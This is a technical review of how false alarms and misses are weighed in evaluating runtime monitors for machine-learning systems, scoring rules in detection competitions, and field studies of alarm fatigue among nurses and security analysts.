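The monitor prevented only half of the accidents over whole runs and reduced availability by 80%, even though its frame-by-frame results looked good. It caught 76% of the frames with detection errors and flagged 8.6% of the others.

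The gap in availability arises because one alarm ends the run. If alarms were independent from frame to frame, a false alarm rate of 8.6% would stop the car after about 12 of its 220 frames on average. Real alarms tend to cluster, but the rate per frame still doesn't predict the rate per trip well. The safety figures are uncertain because they are based on few accidents. A hazard of 15% in 53 runs means about eight accidents. The monitor prevented about four of them, so the true share it can prevent could be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

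A car that could pull away again after a false alarm would lose less time. On the other hand, the simulated car stops instantly, and a needless stop only wastes time because the scoring counts only a collision with the pedestrian. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. Handing control back to the driver, another common fallback, can be dangerous when the driver must react quickly.

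### False alarms that are themselves unsafe

In a second test by Guerin and colleagues, false alarms did reduce safety. A drone that has lost track of its position must land in a city. A network labels each pixel of an onboard image with a class such as road, building or tree, and proposes circular landing sites that seem free of roads and buildings. The monitor re-examines each site at higher resolution and rejects it if it finds a road or building pixel. If it rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The test used 420 images, most of them with added faults such as fog or motion blur.

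The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when scored on whether it rejected unsafe sites. These sum to 1, so the monitor rejected about four in five unsafe sites. Guerin and colleagues then scored the place where the drone would land, with and without the monitor. The safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard.

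Much of the difference comes from false alarms, in which the monitor rejected good sites. The first scoring does not count these. In the second, if the monitor rejects the only good site, the drone comes down by parachute, possibly onto a road. On some images the safety gain was negative, meaning the drone would have been safer without the monitor.

This means a fixed cost ratio describes the problem poorly. Rejecting a good site does almost no harm if an equally good one is nearby. If there isn't one, it can do as much harm as accepting a bad site, and k falls to about 1. One advantage is that both errors now affect safety, so nobody has to decide how much delay is as bad as an accident.

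### Counting only the dangerous misses

Choosing which misses to count matters as much as choosing how to count false alarms. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the three measures to photographs from real roads. They scored several monitors on all images in which the object detector missed something, then only on those in which it missed a stopped car directly ahead. The table shows three of these monitors, including their own, which uses readable rules about weather, lighting and image quality.

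| Monitor | Safety gain, all misses | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain, dangerous misses | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Rule-based | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The share of images with a relevant miss drops from over 40% in most cases to about 0.5%. The neural network catches about 85% of the dangerous misses but flags 77% of the other images, which would make the system almost unusable.

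The monitor proposed by Salvi and colleagues has a safety gain of 0, which means that it caught none of the dangerous misses. They prefer it to the others because it rarely interrupts and has, in their view, a comparable residual hazard. That hazard is small because dangerous misses are rare, and it is still about twice that of random flagging. The comparison is only approximate, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on identical images, and here they don't.

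### Monitors for finding a runway

In April 2026, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used the same measures for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested three monitors, each looking for a different kind of trouble:

- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range for which the designers built the system.
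- An OOD monitor checks whether an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and number of edges are within the usual range of the training images.
- A model-error monitor checks whether the network's internal values resemble those it had when it was right in training.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images. The last two columns give the results as rates.

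| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Model error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| Conditions + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| Conditions + model error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
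| OOD + model error | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Random rejection would discard about 4 correct results for each error it caught. The OOD monitor discards 3.7, which is barely better than chance on these images, and the model-error monitor discards 1.7.

Dario and colleagues found that the safety gain from combining monitors is close to the sum of their separate gains, and they take this as a sign that the monitors complement each other. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same would be true of monitors that rejected images at random. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two catches errors on another 2.3% of images and rejects correct results on another 10.8%. It therefore rejects 4.7 correct results for each error it catches, about the same ratio as rejecting the remaining images at random.

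The OOD monitor rejects more images when they are damaged. The team applied five kinds of damage, including fog, blur and noise, at three strengths each. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught every failure because it rejected every image. In seven of the fifteen conditions, it rejected at least 98% of images. This is reasonable when the network mostly fails, but with the weakest noise the network was still right on 68% of images, and the monitor rejected practically all of those too.

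In light fog the monitor did slightly worse than chance, rejecting 37% of the images with errors and 41% of those without. The usual OOD scoring would count every foggy image it rejected as a success. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because they are rare in practice. They also conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems.

The experiment treats each image separately and doesn't simulate a landing, so it still counts errors rather than measuring their consequences. One rejected image might do no harm if a usable one follows a moment later, but a long series of rejections could leave the crew without guidance close to the ground.

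### When acting on an alarm costs more than the failure

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, October 2026) measured the consequences of alarms in an experiment with simulated robot arms, whose controlling models turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers saved the simulation at regular intervals and restarted it from those points, sometimes letting the robot continue and sometimes making it release the object, back away and try again. They calculated the cost of a third option, stopping and starting over, from the records.

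For this last option there is a highest false alarm rate at which the alarms are still worth acting on:

break-even FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · d · s/a,

where p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures that the monitor catches, s is the cost saved by ending a failing run early, and a is the extra cost of restarting a good one.

One of their monitors raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for a while. With one of the two robot models, 13.7% of runs failed and the monitor caught 87.9% of those. Failing runs last 220 steps and the alarm came at step 133 on average, which saves 87 steps. The team priced time so that a typical successful run costs a tenth of a reset, and at that price the saving is 0.09 resets. A needless restart costs 1.24 resets: 1 for the reset itself and 0.30 for completing the task afresh, less 0.06 for the rest of the interrupted run. The break-even rate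 is therefore

0.159 · 0.879 · 0.09/1.24 ≈ 1.0%.

The monitor's actual false alarm rate was 7.25%, and acting on its alarms used 0.08 more resets per completed task than ignoring them. In this report's terms, k is about 0.07, since a false alarm is 14 times as bad as a missed failure. Even if a monitor recognised every failure at the first step, acting on its alarms would be worthwhile only if its false alarm rate were below about 3%.

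Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues checked their monitors 75 times with ordinary measures of detection and timing, and 61 of the results were favourable. They also compared the cost of using the monitors with the cost of never intervening, and none of those 15 comparisons was favourable. Some of the detection scores were also inflated. Every failure in the data is a run that timed out, so run length alone gives an AUROC of 100%. The monitor for lack of movement scored 97.9% on whole runs, but 63.7% when the team tested it only on the early part of each run.

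The result depends on how often the robot fails. In a weakened set-up with 34% failures, another monitor did reduce costs, by 0.04 resets per task. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language-model agents. Interrupting agents to correct them worsened results, sometimes drastically, where they usually succeed, and helped modestly where they usually fail. Even with an ideal critic, the gains were only about 1 to 3 percentage points. The paper recommends a small pilot to measure how often interventions rescue runs and how often they disrupt them.

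Making the robot back away and try again after an alarm, instead of starting over, cut the extra cost of alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. But it also reduced the number of recoverable failures in the weakened set-ups, in one case from 51 to 41 of 87.

### Assumed costs and simulated faults

These simulations are useful mainly because researchers can replay the same situation with and without the alarm, which is impossible with a real accident, but they still need the right comparison. In *Dual Stress* (2026), a study of simulated navigation around obstacles, full braking from the moment of the alarm avoided 82 of 85 collisions. The researchers had not yet tested the same braking at moments without an alarm, so part of the success may be due to braking at all rather than to the monitor's timing. Random alarms can be too easy to beat as a comparison. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues deliberately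 reversed one monitor's scores, and the reversed monitor still had a lower cost than random alarms in all four test sets.

Some assumptions about cost matter much more than others. In the robot experiment, the team varied the assumed cost of a typical successful run from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, and the monitor always cost more than doing nothing. But a failed run in this simulation wastes only time. If each failure also did damage equivalent to 0.6 of a reset, and the alarms came early enough to prevent it, the monitor would break even by the same formula. A robot that handles glass could easily do more damage than that when it fails.

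The researchers also chose how often faults occurred. In the driving test, a pedestrian stepped out in every run, and the monitor sacrificed the equivalent of about 11 full runs of driving for each accident it prevented. Most people would accept that loss to save a pedestrian. If a pedestrian stepped out in only one run in 1,000 and the monitor stopped the car just as often, the loss would be about 11,000 runs per accident prevented. With fewer image faults the monitor would presumably raise fewer alarms, so the true figure could be much lower, but the experiment can't show how much lower.

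Ferreira and colleagues note that simulations often differ from reality and that unexpected threats can arise in the real world that the simulations don't include. Photographs from real roads avoid the first problem, but they never cover every threat, and they can't show what would have happened if the car had braked.

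## Competitions and public benchmarks that penalise the two errors unequally

Competition organisers must choose a scoring rule, and some have specified how much worse one error is than the other. They have done so for tasks as varied as recognising voices, silencing hospital alarms and finding faults in trucks. Not all of these tasks are strictly anomaly detection, but they all involve false alarms and misses.

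### Formulas that fix the penalties

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run speaker-recognition evaluations since 1996. A system gets a recording and has to decide whether a certain person is speaking in it. Failing to recognise that person is a miss, and hearing them in someone else's voice is a false alarm. For the 2024 edition, NIST (2024) used the expected-cost formula given earlier, with a cost of 1 for both errors. NIST calculates the cost twice, with assumed prevalences of 1% and 0.5%, and divides each result by the cost of the better of two trivial systems, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. At these prevalences, always answering no is cheaper, and the formula becomes

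normalised cost = FNR + β · FPR, where β = (1 − π)/(π · k).

The two values of β are 99 and 199, and the main score averages the two normalised costs. The false alarm rate therefore gets at least 99 times the weight of the miss rate, even though the two errors cost the same. With β = 99, a system with an FPR of 1% and an FNR of 5% would have a normalised cost of 1.04, slightly worse than the 1.00 of a system that never recognises anybody. β would also be 99 if a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm and the prevalence were about 0.1%, so the equal costs mean little without the prevalence.

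The 2015 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge gave more weight to misses. Bedside monitors in intensive care often raise false alarms about heart rhythm, and entrants had to write programs that tell these from genuine ones. A miss here means silencing a genuine alarm, and a false alarm means letting a spurious one through. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, give the score as

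score = 100 · (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 · FN).

The implied cost ratio k equals 5 only for a perfect program, because correct decisions also appear in the formula. With a fixed number of alarms, a small increase in misses lowers the score 1 + 4S times as much as the same increase in false alarms, where S is the score as a fraction. The implied k is therefore 4.3 at a score of 81 and 2.8 at a score of 45.

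A public dataset on truck failures from the manufacturer Scania comes with a simpler rule. A needless check costs 10 and a missed fault costs 500, so

total cost = 10 · FP + 500 · FN,

and k is always 50.

Detectors A and B from the theory sections show how much the choice matters. A has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20%, and B has the reverse. Suppose each receives 1,000 inputs, 100 of them anomalous:

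| Policy | Misses (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | PhysioNet score (higher is better) | Scania cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 20 | 45 | 86.6 | 10,450 |
| Detector B | 5 | 180 | 79.9 | 4,300 |
| Flag nothing | 100 | 0 | 64.3 | 50,000 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 900 | 10.0 | 9,000 |

A wins under the PhysioNet formula and B under the Scania formula. B has 15 fewer misses than A but 135 more false alarms, or nine for each miss avoided. That is worthwhile if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, but not if it is only as bad as about five.

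### Several weightings, or a preference for few false alarms

The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark offers a choice of weights. Numenta, a US company that sells anomaly detection, built it to test detectors on streams of data such as server loads and machine temperatures. Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, both of Numenta, describe how the scoring works:

1. Each labelled anomaly gets a window of time around it. The windows in a file together cover 10% of its length.
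2. The first detection in a window earns points, and more of them the earlier it comes. Later detections in the same window don't count.
3. A detection outside every window loses points, though fewer if it comes just after one.
4. A window without any detection also loses points.

Three profiles set the size of these gains and losses: a standard one, one that penalises false alarms more heavily, and one that penalises misses more heavily. Lavin and Ahmad justify them with two examples. A missed fault in an expensive factory machine can halt production, while a false alarm takes up some of a technician's time. Servers in a data centre can usually tolerate an occasional missed fault, so frequent false alarms may be the greater nuisance.

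In the worked example for the standard profile, a false alarm far from any window subtracts 0.11 points, while an early detection adds almost 1. Nine false alarms therefore cancel out one early detection, but k is higher than nine because the detection also avoids the penalty for a miss.

Other benchmarks favour detectors that raise few false alarms. The European Space Agency's satellite benchmark does this with the F0.5 score, then applies further measures in a fixed order, such as whether the detector identifies the right channels and how well it times its alarms.

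Since 2020, the DCASE challenge (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) has included a task in which entrants get recordings of machines such as fans and gearboxes in normal operation and have to recognise the sound of a fault. *Description and Discussion on DCASE2020 Challenge Task2* (Koizumi, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2020) reports 117 submissions from 40 teams in the first year. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2026 edition is scored. Each type of machine gets an AUROC for its usual operating conditions, another for changed conditions, and a partial AUROC that covers only false alarm rates up to 10%. The official score is the harmonic mean of all these numbers, a kind of average that the lowest values affect most. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (2025) gives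 the same formula.

The published partial AUROCs appear to be rescaled. Under the printed formula, a detector that guesses at random would score about 5%, because it would catch 5% of faults on average at false alarm rates between 0 and 10%. But entries with AUROCs near 50% also have published partial AUROCs near 50%, which fits a common rescaling that puts guessing at 50% and perfect detection at 100%. If the organisers used it, the 2026 winner's 63.5% on a toy drone means it caught about 31% of the faults on average at those false alarm rates. The rescaling also affects the ranking, because without it the partial AUROCs would be much lower and would largely determine the harmonic mean.

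### Did the weights decide who won?

They did in at least one of the PhysioNet challenge's two events. The first event simulated real-time use, with 157 genuine alarms and 343 false ones in the test set. Clifford and colleagues published rates and scores for the nine leading entries, from which the counts can be calculated. The table shows three of these entries and what they would have scored if each miss had been counted once or 15 times instead of five times.

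| Entry | Genuine alarms silenced | False alarms let through | Weight 1 | Weight 5 (official) | Weight 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plešinger et al. | 12 | 42 | 89.2 | 81.4 | 66.8 |
| Couto et al. | 18 | 30 | 90.4 | 79.0 | 60.1 |
| Kalidas and Tamil | 10 | 61 | 85.8 | 79.4 | 67.0 |

With a weight of 1, the score is plain accuracy, and Couto's team would have won. But Plešinger's team comes first among the nine at any weight between about 2.2 and 13, so the organisers didn't need to choose the weight precisely.

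In the second event, programs could also use the 30 seconds after each alarm. Fallet's team won with 85.04 points to 84.96 for Plešinger's. It silenced one genuine alarm and let 33 false ones through, while Plešinger's team silenced four genuine alarms and let 20 false ones through. Plešinger's team would have won if misses had been given any weight from about 1.2 to 4.9, or if Fallet's team had let one more false alarm through. Entrants knew that misses would count more heavily, so they might have tuned their programs differently under another rule.

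The proportion of genuine alarms also affected the ranking. About 31% of the alarms in the first event were genuine. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) warn in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, the challenge's web page, that the recordings don't necessarily represent the false alarm rates of any hospital or manufacturer, and cite reports of units where up to 86% of alarms were false. If 14% of the test alarms had been genuine and each program had kept its error rates, Couto's team would have beaten Plešinger's by 85.4 to 84.8 with the weight still at 5.

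In the first published results on the Numenta benchmark, the detectors ranked in the same order under all three profiles. Numenta's own detector came first, followed by Twitter's and then Skyline, from the online marketplace Etsy. Lavin and Ahmad point out that Skyline lost points under the profile that penalises false alarms because it raised so many alarms, 1,161 against 387 for Numenta's detector. But Twitter's detector raised only 612 and lost more points than Skyline, so the number of alarms doesn't fully explain the losses.

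The order was less stable once more detectors had entered. These results come from the scoreboard that Numenta had posted by November 2016:

| Profile | Numenta HTM | CAD OSE | KNN CAD | Relative Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1 | 69.9 | 58.0 | 54.6 |
| Penalises false alarms more | 63.1 | 67.0 | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| Penalises misses more | 74.3 | 73.2 | 64.8 | 58.8 |

When false alarms count more, CAD OSE overtakes Numenta's detector and Relative Entropy overtakes KNN CAD. Numenta's lead over CAD OSE under the standard profile is too small to mean much. On a later scoreboard, htm-community's *The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark*, the score of Numenta's detector varies between 69.7 and 70.5 depending on its random seed.

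The satellite benchmark's emphasis on precision did not affect which detector ranked first. Kotowski and colleagues report precision and recall for two missions, each with a small and a full set of channels. Recalculating the scores with F2, which favours recall, leaves the same detector in first place in all four comparisons. In the comparison described in the first section, the unpruned detector overtakes the pruned one only when β exceeds about 2.2. However, all of these detectors ran at fixed settings, which someone aiming for a high F2 would presumably have changed.

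The 2026 results of the DCASE challenge (DCASE, 2026) let readers separate the parts of the score. The table gives the harmonic means of the two kinds of AUROC for the best entry from each of the five leading teams.

| Team | AUROC | Partial AUROC | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimura (MERL) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 70.24 |
| Wu (CUMT) | 69.0 | 59.3 | 65.46 |
| Huang (WHU) | 68.1 | 60.7 | 65.45 |
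| Qian (nivic) | 66.7 | 60.2 | 64.43 |
| Yang | 67.5 | 58.8 | 64.30 |

The team from MERL, Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory, came first on both measures. Qian's team ranked above Yang's because of the partial AUROC. If the partial AUROC had counted for slightly more, Huang's team would have taken second place from Wu's.

NIST's evaluations have no public winner. Participants may publish their own results but may not advertise their rank or claim to have won, and they need written consent to compare themselves with other named teams. NIST's summary leaves out the teams' names. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 teams took part and that systems combining sound and video did much better than those using only one.

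### How well trivial systems score

A score is easier to interpret next to the score of a system that always gives the same answer. NIST builds this comparison into its formula, so a normalised cost of 1 means that a system is no better than that baseline. Dividing by a constant can't change a ranking at one setting, but NIST averages two settings, so normalising can affect the ranking. If a system had the same error rates at both settings, averaging the raw costs would give the FPR 132 times the weight of the FNR, while averaging the normalised costs gives it 149 times.

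The PhysioNet score has no such reference point. In the first event, a program that left every alarm alone would have scored 31.4, and one that silenced every alarm would have scored 30.4. The second program would miss every emergency. If each miss counts as five false alarms, it makes 785 weighted errors, compared with 343 for the first. The scores are still close because the second program also makes more correct decisions.

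This can make a harmful program look useful. The organisers' simplest example entry scored 41.4, ten points more than leaving the alarms alone. But it silenced 38 genuine alarms and let 192 false ones through, for a total of 382 weighted errors, compared with 343 for leaving the alarms alone. The winner made 102 weighted errors, so its normalised cost would be 102/343, or 0.30.

Under the Scania costs, the better trivial policy is to check every truck if more than about 2% have the fault, and otherwise to check none. In the invented example, 10% are faulty, and checking every truck costs 9,000. The normalised cost is then 0.48 for detector B and 1.16 for detector A, so A is worse than using no detector at all, which you couldn't tell from its raw total of 10,450 alone.

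The Numenta benchmark sets the score of a detector that never raises an alarm to 0 and that of a perfect one to 100:

normalised score = 100 · (raw score − silent detector's score) / (perfect score − silent detector's score).

In the first results, a detector that output random numbers scored 16.8 under the standard profile and 25.9 under the profile that counts misses more heavily. Lavin and Ahmad explain that the benchmark's software searches for the threshold that gives each detector its best score, which helps even a random one. Later tests with many sets of random numbers averaged 11.0 and 19.5 under the same two profiles.

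A simple threshold rule did far better. The rule is part of Numenta's detector, but htm-community, a volunteer group that maintains its own version of the benchmark, entered it separately to show how powerful it is on these data. It scored 50.8 under the standard profile, ahead of Twitter's detector at 47.1 and Etsy's at 35.7. A score of 50, halfway to perfect, is therefore much less impressive than it sounds.

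The DCASE organisers publish F1 scores but don't use them for the ranking. A system can do well on F1 by flagging every recording as faulty. Half of the test recordings contain a fault, so this gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. The best entries of at least three teams flagged every recording on all five machines. The overall winner had a lower F1 than these entries on four of the five machines, between 56.3% and 65.0%.

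A detector can also score well by detecting the wrong events. The satellite benchmark's second mission includes 613 unusual but planned events, such as manoeuvres and resets, and only 31 anomalies. The main results count both as events to detect. A fairly simple method scored 0.949 on the small set of channels, but Kotowski and colleagues found that no method could accurately identify the nine real anomalies in that test. Engineers don't want alarms about manoeuvres they ordered themselves, so the main score gives credit for some of the alarms that the benchmark's emphasis on precision is meant to prevent. Kotowski and colleagues also report results for anomalies alone.

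### Who sets the threshold

The weights in a scoring rule matter in practice only if someone uses them to choose a threshold, and the evaluations handle this differently.

NIST requires each system to report a log-likelihood ratio for every recording. It then applies the thresholds log 99 and log 199, which are the best ones for its two settings if the reported ratios are accurate. A system that ranks recordings well but reports exaggerated ratios will make too many errors at these thresholds. NIST calculates both the cost at these thresholds and the lowest cost that any threshold could have achieved, and the difference measures the loss from poor calibration. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a 2026 speaker challenge, also assumes equal costs and a prevalence of 1%, but it uses only the lowest achievable cost, as a secondary measure, so it doesn't test calibration.

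PhysioNet entrants submitted complete programs that made yes-or-no decisions on hidden data, so a badly chosen threshold hurt their score. The Numenta software tunes one threshold for each detector on the same data it uses for scoring, so its results are best cases that a user who has to choose a threshold in advance may not reach.

The DCASE ranking uses only the anomaly scores, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. DCASE's *Noise-aware Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection for Machine Condition Monitoring* (2026) also asks entrants to label every recording normal or anomalous, and these labels show how hard it is to choose a threshold. Two of the entries that labelled every recording anomalous had official scores of about 62, higher than the organisers' baseline of 59.8. An entry from the research institute JAIST scored 61.0, but at its own threshold it caught 7% to 19% of the faults, depending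 on the machine. Even the winner's threshold for the toy drone gives a false alarm rate of about 17%, which is outside the range that the partial AUROC covers.

### Where the weights came from

Organisers usually explain which error should count more, but seldom why it should count five times or 99 times as much. Clifford and colleagues wanted to penalise silencing a true alarm "especially harshly" because the events behind such alarms are life-threatening. That is a reason for a weight above 1, but not for choosing 5 over 3 or 20. They were still testing the formula when the challenge opened in February 2015, and the sample software for entrants counted each kind of error without calculating a final score.

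The choice of weight can have lasting effects. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a review of research on hospital alarms, includes 20 publications that came out of this challenge. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* avoids the weight by reporting the winners' error rates. They silenced 88% of false alarms but also 8% of genuine ones, or 80% and 1% with the extra 30 seconds. A hospital can judge those figures by its own standards. Clifford and colleagues call it debatable whether the second pair would be acceptable in a clinic.

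Lavin and Ahmad describe two of their three profiles as "somewhat arbitrary". They chose the weights for the other, the standard profile, so that random detections made 10% of the time would score zero on average. This makes the scale convenient, but it is unrelated to the actual cost of a false alarm. The arbitrary starting values are less of a problem because users can change the weights and rescore all the detectors.

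NIST lists its costs and prevalences without giving reasons for them. It also revises them, and Greenberg and colleagues include updated cost parameters among the new features of the 2024 edition. Results from before and after such a change are directly comparable only if someone recalculates the old ones from the systems' original outputs.

*Improving Anomalous Sound Detection through Pseudo-anomalous Set Selection and Pseudo-label Utilization* (2025) says that people who monitor machines set thresholds to minimise false alarms. This supports scoring detectors at low false alarm rates, but it doesn't settle whether the limit should be 1% or 10%. At a false alarm rate of 10%, a machine checked once a minute would produce about six false alarms an hour, which few factories would tolerate.

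The satellite benchmark has the closest link to its users, because engineers from the European Space Agency's operations centre helped design the evaluation. They supplied an order of priorities, which is easier to agree on than a cost. Kotowski and colleagues expect the priorities to differ in other uses and acknowledge that some of their measures may look too strict.

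## Field studies and surveys of what each error costs

Competition organisers mostly set their penalties by judgement. Hospitals and security teams deal with false alarms and misses every day, so their experience gives some help in estimating the cost ratio. It also raises a doubt about the expected-cost formula, because people may treat alarms differently once they learn that most are false.

### Rare events and low precision

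The doubt goes back to an argument about computer security that Axelsson made in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Suppose a small network records 100,000 events a day and two of them are intrusions. By Bayes' rule,

precision = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR].

Here π is 0.00002. A detector that catches every intrusion and flags one ordinary event in 100,000 has a precision of 0.00002/(0.00002 + 0.00001), or about two-thirds. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same FPR, precision falls to 58%. But an FPR of 0.1%, which would look excellent on most benchmarks, produces 100 false alarms a day and a precision of 2%, even if the detector catches every intrusion. Precision depends mostly on the FPR because nearly all events are ordinary.

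A detector with low precision can still be useful. Catching two intrusions along with 100 false alarms is worthwhile if a miss is worse than 50 false alarms, and a security officer could probably look at 102 alarms in a day. Axelsson's objection is that the officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms, even with enough time to check them all. Axelsson knew of no experiments on intrusion detection, so this was a guess based on research into power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false.

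At one real security operations centre (a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks), precision was far lower than in Axelsson's example. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. The team of nine faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, though from 2020 a router handled some of them automatically.

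These figures don't translate directly into a cost ratio. At least 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", which correctly matched a rule but had an innocent explanation, such as old software that the organisation knowingly keeps. An analyst can dismiss a familiar benign trigger at a glance but may need to investigate a new one, so c_alarm varies a lot between alerts. One attack can also set off many alerts. The 0.01% amounts to roughly 10,000 alerts, but the centre recorded only 11 successful attacks in the period, and in one of them a single compromised server set off more than 1,000 alerts.

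### Response times in hospitals

Studies of hospital monitors show most directly what people do after many false alarms. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By that standard, 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward were nonactionable. Many of these were accurate. In intensive care, 95% of heart-rate alarms correctly described the patient, but only 1% required action.

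The team then looked at potentially critical alarms that went off with no clinician in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window, and counted the same patient's nonactionable alarms in the two hours before each alarm. All times in the table are in minutes.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled time | Ward, modelled time | Ward, observed median |
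|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 | 8.3 |

The modelled times double or triple, but the last column is less consistent. On the ward, the median response was fastest after the most alarms. The delay appears among the slowest responses. Nurses reached three-quarters of the alarms within 57.6 minutes in the most exposed group, against 17.8 minutes in the least exposed. That group had only 58 alarms. The sample was also too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were, so some of the delay may come from busy nurses rather than distrust of the monitor.

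A larger study at the same hospital in 2017 covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Nurses came sooner if they had already responded to an alarm that needed intervention, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*. They also responded much faster to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, in 1.2 minutes. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* quotes the researchers' view that long-term exposure to nonactionable alarms may matter more than exposure in the last few hours. If so, comparing one patient's alarms over two hours would miss much of the effect.

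Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that frequent false alarms are harmful, but show less clearly how much they change behaviour. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of wearable monitors, found 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed, and in some hospitals staff had deliberately turned alarms off. These counts don't show how large the effects were. In a survey of 175 intensive-care nurses, *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care Among Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) found only a weak association between alarm fatigue and reasons for missed care, both of which the nurses reported themselves.

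Overrides of drug warnings are also hard to interpret. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) found that prescribers became more likely to override an alert with each additional one. But repeat alerts often concerned refills for patients who had already taken the drug without trouble, and overriding those may reflect good judgement rather than fatigue.

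Response times can also change while the detector stays the same. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) reports that response times fell by about 15% to 23% among nurses who received a simple reminder. A hospital that measured the effect of false alarms before and after such a programme could get different results for the same monitor.

### Security analysts under many false alarms

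Axelsson's missing experiment now exists, at least on a small scale. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*, recruited 52 people, largely through university computing courses and mailing lists, and analysed the results of 51. Each judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities and decided whether to pass each one on to a senior analyst. In one group half of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. (These are shares of the alarms, so they equal 1 − precision and not the FPR.)

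| Median result | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Passed-on alarms that were genuine | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall from 80% to 33% comes from the second group's lower share of genuine alarms, though Layman and Roden also discuss possible psychological causes. Someone who passes on 83% of genuine alarms and 21% of false ones would score 80% with 25 alarms of each kind, but 39% with the second group's mix of 7 genuine and 43 false. The average share of correct decisions was nearly the same in both groups, at 75% and 76%.

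The extra time is harder to attribute to something else, since both groups judged the same number of alarms. The share of genuine alarms passed on did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence of no effect. The means were 78% and 69%, the second group saw only seven genuine alarms, and the session lasted about an hour, which is hardly long enough for fatigue that builds up over months.

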